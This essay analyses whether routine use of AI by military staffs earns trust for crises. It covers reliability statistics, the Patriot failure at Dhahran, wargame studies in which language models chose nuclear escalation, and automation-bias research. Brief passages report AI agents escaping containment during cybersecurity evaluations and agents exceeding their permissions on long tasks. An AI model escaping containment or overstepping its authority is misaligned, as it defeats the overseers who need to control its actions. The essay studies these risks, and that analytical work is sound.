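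The record must also be free of unnoticed failures. Strait Command's officers mostly stopped checking in the spring, so nobody examined many of the later uses counted as clean. If a staff notices one error in four, the true failure rate after 3,000 uses without a noticed failure could be as high as 0.4 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 500 outputs rises to 87 percent. The six correct calls on ship movements bear most directly on the minister's question, but six is too few for the 3/n shortcut. The exact equation gives an upper bound of nearly 40 percent on the failure rate for those calls.

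### When every staff uses the same model

This arithmetic assumes that each use is an independent test. For an assessor who doubts that assumption, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, add a second number to the calculation, the probability that one failure follows another. If that probability equals the ordinary failure rate, the tests are independent and the rule of three holds. If it is 1, the system either always works or always fails, and 3,000 clean uses provide no more evidence than one.

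If each failure instead has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, 3,000 uses without a failure provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The chance of any failure among the 500 crisis outputs stays at about 40 percent, but failures now come in runs that average ten, so staff might have to catch a whole night of bad summaries rather than one. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic".

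AI failures probably cluster. If ten headquarters give the same model the same question and the same reports, the result is closer to one test of the model than to ten. GenAI.mil's two million weekly users therefore provide fewer than two million independent tests a week.

Staffs across the ministry may also make the same mistake if they rely on one model. If ten staffs each have a one in ten chance of misjudging whether some warships are leaving port for an exercise, and they judge independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one model, it could be close to one in ten. The model's answers may vary from run to run, but an official who received ten similar assessments could easily take them for ten separate confirmations. Kleinberg and Raghavan described the general problem in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result,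 a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgements would, because the failures coincide.

Buying from several vendors, as Trump's memorandum prescribes, helps less than it might seem, because models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Possible causes include overlapping training text from the internet and similar training on human feedback. Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, which makes the exact figures less certain.

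*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) offers a less troubling explanation for shared errors, which is that some questions are so hard that two unconnected models would both get them wrong. If a ministry compares two vendors' assessments during a crisis and both are wrong, the reason makes no immediate difference, but it does matter for choosing a remedy. An analyst with her own sources might catch an error that comes from shared training text, but if the question itself is hard, she may get it wrong too.

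### How a crisis changes the conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested or used and those in which it must work. In a crisis, several such differences appear at once.

In a crisis, an AI assistant has to deal almost entirely with events that are rare in peacetime. Strait Command's assistant had summarised hundreds of quiet mornings but never a collision, so its record contains almost nothing about how it handles one.

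In a crisis, the adversary also starts to choose what information the system receives. This breaks the rule of three's assumption that the next task is drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones. If one report in a million misleads the model, a staff may go for years without encountering one by chance, but an adversary who finds one can send it when it will do the most damage.

Information also goes missing in a crisis, when jamming cuts off a sensor, a patrol aircraft stays on the ground, or a partner stops sharing reports. The assistant can still write a fluent summary from what remains, which may look no different from the previous day's. If nobody was reporting on tugs on the night of the collision, Strait Command's assistant could not detect that tugs were missing from its data.

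Finally, staff and software run for longer in a crisis. A headquarters that normally stops work at six may work around the clock for a week and leave its software running the whole time.

Part of a system's earlier record may still count as evidence when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors tend either to reuse all of the earlier evidence or to throw it away, and they propose a method that gives it partial weight. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and must now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving situations in either season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. To calculate how confident the assessor should be that the summer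 failure rate is below one in 1,000, the method takes the most pessimistic answer consistent with those beliefs.

On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter runs provide only as much evidence as about 120 clean summer runs. After 200 summer runs, adding the 1,000 winter runs raises the assessor's confidence from 84 percent to about 90 percent, and the benefit levels off as winter runs accumulate.

That ratio of roughly eight to one comes from a single worked example, and other inputs would change it. But the example is favourable, because the car, its software and the streets all stay the same, the weather improves, and the assessor has good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. In a crisis, an officer has good reason to think conditions are worse than in everyday use.

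A more hopeful idea from the same field is "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues in which a self-driving car starts in restricted service, where the risk is small, and safe operation at each stage supports wider use at the next. This is probably the best formal version of the argument for starting AI in the office, and it works as long as each stage resembles the one after it. Summarising harbour traffic in March is good preparation for summarising it in June, but a night with sailors in the water is very different. Realistic exercises could fill only part of that gap.

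### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A Patriot missile defense system that worked well for a few hours at a time failed in February 1991 because its crew left it running for days. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reconstructed the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

Engineers designed the Patriot air defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to operate it for only a few hours before moving on. In the Gulf War, crews kept batteries at fixed sites for long periods and used them against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

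When the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last radar detection to predict where the object would appear next. The radar then searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

The fault was in how the computer handled time. Its clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on and stored the count as a whole number. For the prediction, the computer had to convert the count to a decimal number, but its 24-bit registers held too few digits to do this exactly. The resulting error was small at first, but it grew with the count and moved the range gate further from the missile.

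| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received data from Israeli crews showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials knew that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grew steadily with time, so they could have calculated that it would reach that point after about 20 hours, but according to GAO they did not. They thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a stretch.

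They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify how long. Any crew could have removed the error by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

On 25 February Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. When a Scud came in, the system's radar searched the wrong part of the sky, and the battery never engaged the missile. It hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, one day before the corrected software reached Dhahran.

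Short runs could not have revealed how serious the clock error was. If crews had carried out 10,000 four-hour exercises without losing a target to it, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on that kind of failure at 0.03 percent per exercise. But a battery left on for 100 hours would still have looked for the Scud 687 metres from its actual position.

The comparison with AI has limits. The Patriot's fault was a fixed arithmetic error, so anyone who ran the system for long enough would have found it, and the Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults. Language models behave less regularly, and there may be no single number to check. The Dhahran failure shows that a system can pass every short test and fail a long one, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI systems will do so.

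The case also gives some support to people who want early use, because operational use revealed the fault two weeks before the deaths. The Israelis found the shift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and they passed on the results. American commanders had recorders too, but chose not to use them for fear that the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. A clear instruction to restart every few hours would probably have been enough to prevent the failure, unlike in the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, when the Patriot fired at aircraft it should have left alone.

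### A new model starts a new record

The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the war, but the Patriot remained recognisably the same system. An AI supplier can replace the whole model, and the best available model changes often.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Citing the same research, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

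A headquarters that makes 60 checked uses a day needs 50 days to collect the 3,000 in the earlier example. By then another model typically leads the index, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release. If the headquarters switches, n returns to zero, because all 3,000 clean uses were of the old model. Strait Command's officers stayed confident after their supplier replaced the model in November, even though most or all of the six correct calls on ship movements came from the old one.

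Starting from zero with each new model may be too strict. New models usually beat old ones in tests, and the reasoning about winter and summer driving can extend to a replacement system if assessors have good grounds to think it is no worse than the old one, though Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left updates to later work. But a new model can be better on average and still fail at something its predecessor handled well, and the Epoch index measures general capability rather than reliability at a particular headquarters' work.

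A military doesn't have to switch models when a new one tops the index. It could keep one version for a year and build up a record of its performance. It would then enter a crisis with a model it understood well but that was several generations behind, after a year of pressure from its own procurement policy to update every month.

### Language models in simulated crises

Real crises are too rare to provide a record of how language models perform in them, so researchers have tested the models in simulated ones. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as military and foreign-policy decision-makers for rival nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory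 ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The human comparison is still valuable because most later studies lack one.

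The richest recent simulation is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and the models were given descriptions of them without numbers or rankings. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

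In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations. Actual use of tactical nuclear weapons was also common. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model ever picked any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

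Of Payne's results, the effect of deadlines is the most relevant to trust built on everyday use. Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and lost all four of its games against the other models, but it won six of eight when there was one. Payne scored each action on a scale where nuclear signalling starts at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's median highest score per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

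GPT-5.2 surprised its opponents near the deadline. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for threatening more than it carried out. On turn 19 Gemini cited that reputation and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign against military targets, which the game's accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had a long and consistent record of GPT-5.2's behaviour, but nearly all of it came from before the deadline was close enough to matter.

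Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, because he built each deadline into its scenario instead of varying it separately. He argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for time pressure to be the likelier cause. Twenty-one games is also a small sample. Still, anyone who had assessed GPT-5.2 only on the games without deadlines would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious.

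Even the language of a prompt can change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same history of nine escalating rounds between two fictional nations and asked for the tenth move. Only one nation had nuclear weapons, and the other could not retaliate. Only the language changed, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

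### Playing a leader and advising a staff

A sceptic can object that none of these games resembles what Strait Command's assistant does. A model playing a president has a contest to win and an opponent who bluffs, so it may well produce the dramatic escalation common in novels and wargame reports. The assistant writes an assessment, which an officer can discard. Touchent's own experience supports the objection, because the role a model is given evidently changes its behaviour. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the decision was a move in an academic game.

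The best reply comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. An earlier benchmark of foreign-policy recommendations had found that models differ widely and that their recommendations depend on which country they are advising. In the 2026 study, eight models recommended courses of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the order of the options, and gave every prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

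As advisers, the models were much more restrained about nuclear weapons. Each recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Payne counted whole games and Jensen's team counted single answers, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the contrast still favours the sceptic. Nuclear threats were more frequent, appearing in 8 to 22 percent of responses, depending on the model.

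The models remained inconsistent when they served as advisers. Five runs of the same escalation prompt all gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks only once can't tell whether the model would give a different answer if asked again. Asking five times would expose the disagreement, but it wouldn't show which answer was right. Consistency doesn't guarantee sound advice either, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

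When the researchers added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. It did not change significantly for the other five models. Routine requests, such as one for a fuel table, rarely include the messages about national survival that are common in a crisis, so a year of routine prompts would not have revealed the effect in those three models.

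The country being advised mattered more. Averaged across models, 31 percent of recommendations to North Korea included a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10 percent of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate. Still, a staff using an assistant to predict a rival's next move could get quite different results from one using it to plan its own.

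The benchmark has weaknesses. The models answered a single multiple-choice question and could not negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. The benchmark had no expert human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another almost as much as the models did. A military assistant with its own instructions and documents could also behave differently from the underlying model.

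None of these studies measured the same model on office work and then in a crisis, so they can't show that performance drops between the two. But they do undermine the assumption that a model's behavior is consistent enough for a staff to learn it during routine work and rely on it in a crisis.

### Agents and longer tasks

Most everyday prompts require one answer, while an agent may take hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions on one step in 10,000, and the steps are independent. The chance that it does so at least once is 0.05 percent for a five-step travel claim and about 18 percent for a 2,000-step job. A staff that used the agent for 1,000 of these travel claims would more likely than not see no such errors.

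An agent is also more likely to run into the limits of its authority on longer tasks. When it fills in a form, it seldom needs to exceed its permissions to produce the result it was asked for. A clean record on forms is therefore evidence that the agent is accurate, but only weak evidence that it will stop at the limits of its authority, because it has rarely reached them.

This worry is more than theoretical. In the summer of 2026, four leading developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. Because four companies were affected, a military force can't count on avoiding the problem by changing supplier. The disclosures don't give a failure rate, though, because they leave out the runs in which agents stayed contained. Cybersecurity tests also give agents more reason to probe barriers than logistics work does, and most work on GenAI.mil is closer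 to logistics.

Developers can look for rare behaviour before a system goes into wide use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may behave safely in a small trial and still produce dangerous output among billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then use the highest of those probabilities to forecast what will happen at larger volumes. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, including for behaviour such as power-seeking actions. This method would help a force that plans to extend the same kind of work to many more people, but it helps less when the work changes, as when an agent moves from handling forms to working on networks.

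Army Cyber Command is closer to the difficult case, because its agents work on networks and are given more freedom when they perform well. Before giving an agent more freedom, General Eubank's staff would need to know what it does when it cannot finish a job within its permissions. They cannot learn this from its past performance if it has only had jobs it could finish.

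## How daily use leads people to overtrust or distrust a system

People who work with an AI system form an opinion of it whether or not its record justifies one. They may trust it too much, through complacency or automation bias. Complacency means checking a system less because it has rarely failed. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. People may also trust a system too little, through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine.

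Psychologists have produced complacency and automation bias in laboratories since the 1990s, often with volunteers flying simulated aircraft. When researchers later tested cadets and soldiers, they found less automation bias than many critics of military AI expected, and sometimes a clear preference for human advice. But the participants in those tests were using the system for the first time, so the results don't show how a year of daily use would affect their trust in it.

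### How checking fades

In January, an analyst at Strait Command checks the assistant's summary against its source reports. She has other work to do, and each morning that the summary is right, she checks it a little less carefully. She never decides to stop checking, but her attention moves to other work because the summary rarely needs it.

Meanwhile the errors become rarer and harder to spot. Staff notice the obvious ones, such as a ship in the wrong harbour, and learn how to avoid them. The ones that remain tend to look right. AI errors today are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?*

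After a while, checking an AI assistant's work seems like a waste of time. Suppose an analyst takes five minutes to check each item and catches every error. She spends 50 minutes for each error she finds if the assistant gets one item in ten wrong, but nearly 17 hours if it gets one in 200 wrong. Few commanders will think that much work worthwhile if the error is as minor as a misspelt port. Once she checks less, she finds fewer errors, which makes the assistant's record look better.

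She may be right to stop checking fuel tables. Checking less is a mistake only if the errors she would have caught matter more than the time she saves. But she formed the habit over months when a wrong summary meant an awkward email for the headquarters. On the night of the collision, a wrong summary would do thousands of times more harm, and she still checks as little as before.

### The laboratory evidence

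*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

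For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed.

In another version of the experiment, the participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions, and they caught the failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. So people were able to see the failures, but missed them when they also had to fly a plane. Staff officers nearly always have other work to do while they monitor a system.

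This result complicates the idea, which Pfaff took from Zerilli, that the most reliable systems are the most dangerous. Kahn and colleagues make a similar argument from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But the two kinds of automation differ in both accuracy and consistency. In the 1993 experiment, some of the people given automation with constant accuracy had a version that was constantly poor. Consistency may contribute as much to the errors as high accuracy does, in which case a consistently mediocre assistant won't keep its users alert.

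Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) had 80 student volunteers fly a simulated flight with gauges that were always right. Half also had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to mention an event, the people using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, while people with only the gauges missed it 3 percent of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the people using it took that action about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted the aid.

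Researchers call these errors of omission and commission. At Strait Command, an omission error would be failing to ask about the missing tugs because the summary didn't mention them. A commission error would be acting on the assistant's estimate that the warships are on an exercise when they are not.

Scharre's case for early use assumes that people who use AI more will develop better intuitions about its limits. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports complacency in experts as well as beginners and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome it. The review also reports that automation bias affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

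### Training that includes failures

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an automated aid's advice more after experiencing its failures in training. In the study, 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some were told that the aid could be wrong, while others received wrong advice from it during training. The study then measured how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

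Participants who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but still didn't check everything they should have. The participants who followed false advice tended to be those who had checked least, though many people who checked too little didn't follow it.

Training in which people experience system failures seems to reduce complacency but not eliminate it. This fits the 2010 review's claim that training can't prevent complacency, if "prevent" means "eliminate". The laboratory study had 24 participants and can't show whether the effect lasts for months. Warning people about failures worked less well than having them experience failures, so a headquarters that only tells its staff that AI makes mistakes will probably reduce complacency less.

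A headquarters could maintain the effect by planting errors in the assistant's output, recording who reports them, and correcting the unreported ones within the hour. This would also show what share of errors its staff catch. But an error planted in a live summary might reach someone who acts on it, and staff may learn what planted errors look like. Officers who meet too many of them could also come to distrust a good system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of a gentler method, which is to design software that makes users engage with its output and verify it independently.

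### What users can tell about reliability

A user can correctly notice that one assistant is better than another (sensitivity) and still be badly wrong about how good either is (poor calibration). *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, treats sensitivity and calibration as separate abilities and examines how both depend on how much people have used a system and how conspicuous its errors are.

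Routine use shows people many of a system's errors, but mostly the conspicuous ones. An officer who has corrected forty wrong date formats knows that the assistant makes that mistake, but she has had much less opportunity to learn how often it leaves out a crucial report, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to correct.

The kind of error also matters. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that in earlier research misses and false alarms had unequal effects on compliance (whether people act when a system alerts them) and reliance (whether they carry on when it stays silent). An assistant that writes summaries leaves out most of its source material, so its users depend on it mostly through reliance, probably without thinking of it as a decision.

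A system can also become less reliable without its users being told. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used aids that were initially 75 or 90 percent reliable. The aids' reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percent without notice. The analysis tracks whether users had reported a change after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

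A small drop in an aid's accuracy is hard to notice in daily use. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time makes about ten errors in 100 tasks, and if its accuracy falls to 85 percent, it makes about 15. Even a user who caught every error would have about a one in ten chance of counting ten or fewer in 100 tasks after the drop, and so noticing no decline. A user who catches one error in four would expect to go from seeing two or three errors to seeing about four. When Strait Command's supplier replaced the model in November, the officers had about a month to notice any decline, and by then they had mostly stopped checking.

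### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting tested about 1,000 adult members of the public in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*).

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from certain features of its shape. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or wholly hidden. After participants answered, a "team member" recommended an identification, and they could keep their first answer or switch. In some rounds no advice arrived, and the first answer stood. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether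 the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was described as well tested, they switched most often for a human, but when it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. The description made little difference overall, since extensive testing raised switching in response to AI advice by only about 1.7 percentage points. Participants switched more when the task was hard and less when they had done well during practice.

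The best-known result concerns experience with AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The estimated chance that people would change their answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

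If officers follow the same curve as they gain experience, routine use could make them more gullible before it makes them wiser, and a force would want its staff past the peak before a crisis. It is far from certain that they do, because the study compared different people at one moment and did not track anyone as their score on the index changed. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, so the results for high scorers come from relatively few people. Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because much of the advice was right.

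### The West Point comparison

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the task for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

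| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched, as a share of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched, according to the paper's text (denominator not stated) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested (same text) | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing (same text) | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
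| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their minds much less often than the public in both sets of switching rates the paper gives. In its tables, cadets switched in 14 percent of the 2,072 rounds in which they received advice, and the public switched in 23 percent of 6,254 such rounds. The rates in its text are about half as high. Including the rounds without advice doesn't explain the gap, since that would lower the cadets' rate only from 14 percent to about 12.

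The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but almost equally often for a human and an AI. The public barely reacted to either difference. The cadets' response to testing is encouraging, because a person with calibrated trust should care how well a system has been tested. But the cadets learned about the testing from a sentence the researchers had written. If an officer relies on what others tell her about testing, her trust will be only as well calibrated as theirs, and some of those people at the Pentagon have adoption targets to meet.

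The cadets clearly showed less automation bias than the public. The percentages in the table are shares of 516 cadet rounds and 1,592 public rounds, including rounds in which the AI's advice was right. Looking only at easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

The public may simply have been bad at the task. They got 52 percent right in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap between the two groups after adjusting for practice scores, so poor performance probably isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that military education and AI training helped the cadets, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also American and mostly male, and they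 took the test three years after the public did, when far more people had used a chatbot.

The figures for aversion look less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But AI advice arrived in 44 percent of the cadets' 2,360 rounds, and half of those rounds were easy, which gives about 519 easy rounds with advice before any are excluded. They report 516. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and they report 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If it does, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept her answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. True aversion could then be far below 44 percent, and the study would not show that aversion was more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues also caution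 that participants may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

The design also gave participants little chance to become complacent. Each had ten rounds with advisers who were wrong about half the time, so nobody had a long run of success with them. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It measures how people treat a stranger's advice, but Strait Command's staff are familiar with their assistant after a year of use.

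### Soldiers deciding whether to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, based on a reconstruction of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, despite widespread fears of automation bias, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

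*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes a study that Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that this is one study with clear limitations.

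Participants who were male, politically conservative or vengeful towards the adversary also tended to give more approvals, according to a reader's summary of the paper in the comments under Schneier's post.

Preferring human sources is a mistake only if the humans are no more accurate than the machine. An officer who has never used a system may be trusting it appropriately when she hesitates to kill bystanders on its recommendation. The effect of explanations is also ambiguous. According to the abstract, they promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", and they may have. But detail also makes a bad recommendation more convincing. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, looked right partly because it was in the proper format. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations which are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Explanations should be judged by whether they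 help people reject wrong recommendations as well as accept right ones.

In an Australian experiment by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*), AI advice made no detectable difference. The experiment had 81 officer cadets play the gunner of a remote weapon covering a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a rifle or a camera, for example, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software puts on a screen, and some of the labels were wrong.

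Neither correct nor incorrect labels changed the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to disregard the software. That seems plausible, and it suggests the finding might not extend to the officers at Strait Command, who can't see the warships. A headquarters gets most of its information as text, and if an assistant wrote that text, the officers can check it only against the reports it was based on.

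Paul Lushenko's surveys of the American military measure attitudes rather than behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, *AI, trust, and the war room*, he asked officers about hypothetical AI systems whose features varied. In earlier work with Robert Sparrow, he surveyed cadets. Kahn and colleagues summarise the results as showing that respondents trust AI in theory and take a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. These opinions are sensible, but surveys can't show whether an officer who holds them opens the source reports at seven in the morning.

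### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Some disturbing evidence of overtrust comes from wartime use. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, a system that scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. *Black Box Warfare* repeats this claim in a passage quoted under Schneier's post, and puts the number of targets identified in the early weeks of the campaign at more than 37,000.

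The Israeli military rejected the account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends Israeli practice on similar grounds, arguing that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. It also lists automation bias among the technical challenges.

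Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. In a footnote, they write that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation.

That investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, supports parts of both accounts. Lavender's percentage scores let the military produce many potential targets quickly, and another tool did a week's work in 30 minutes. Several officers had long worried that the speed hid flaws in the technology.

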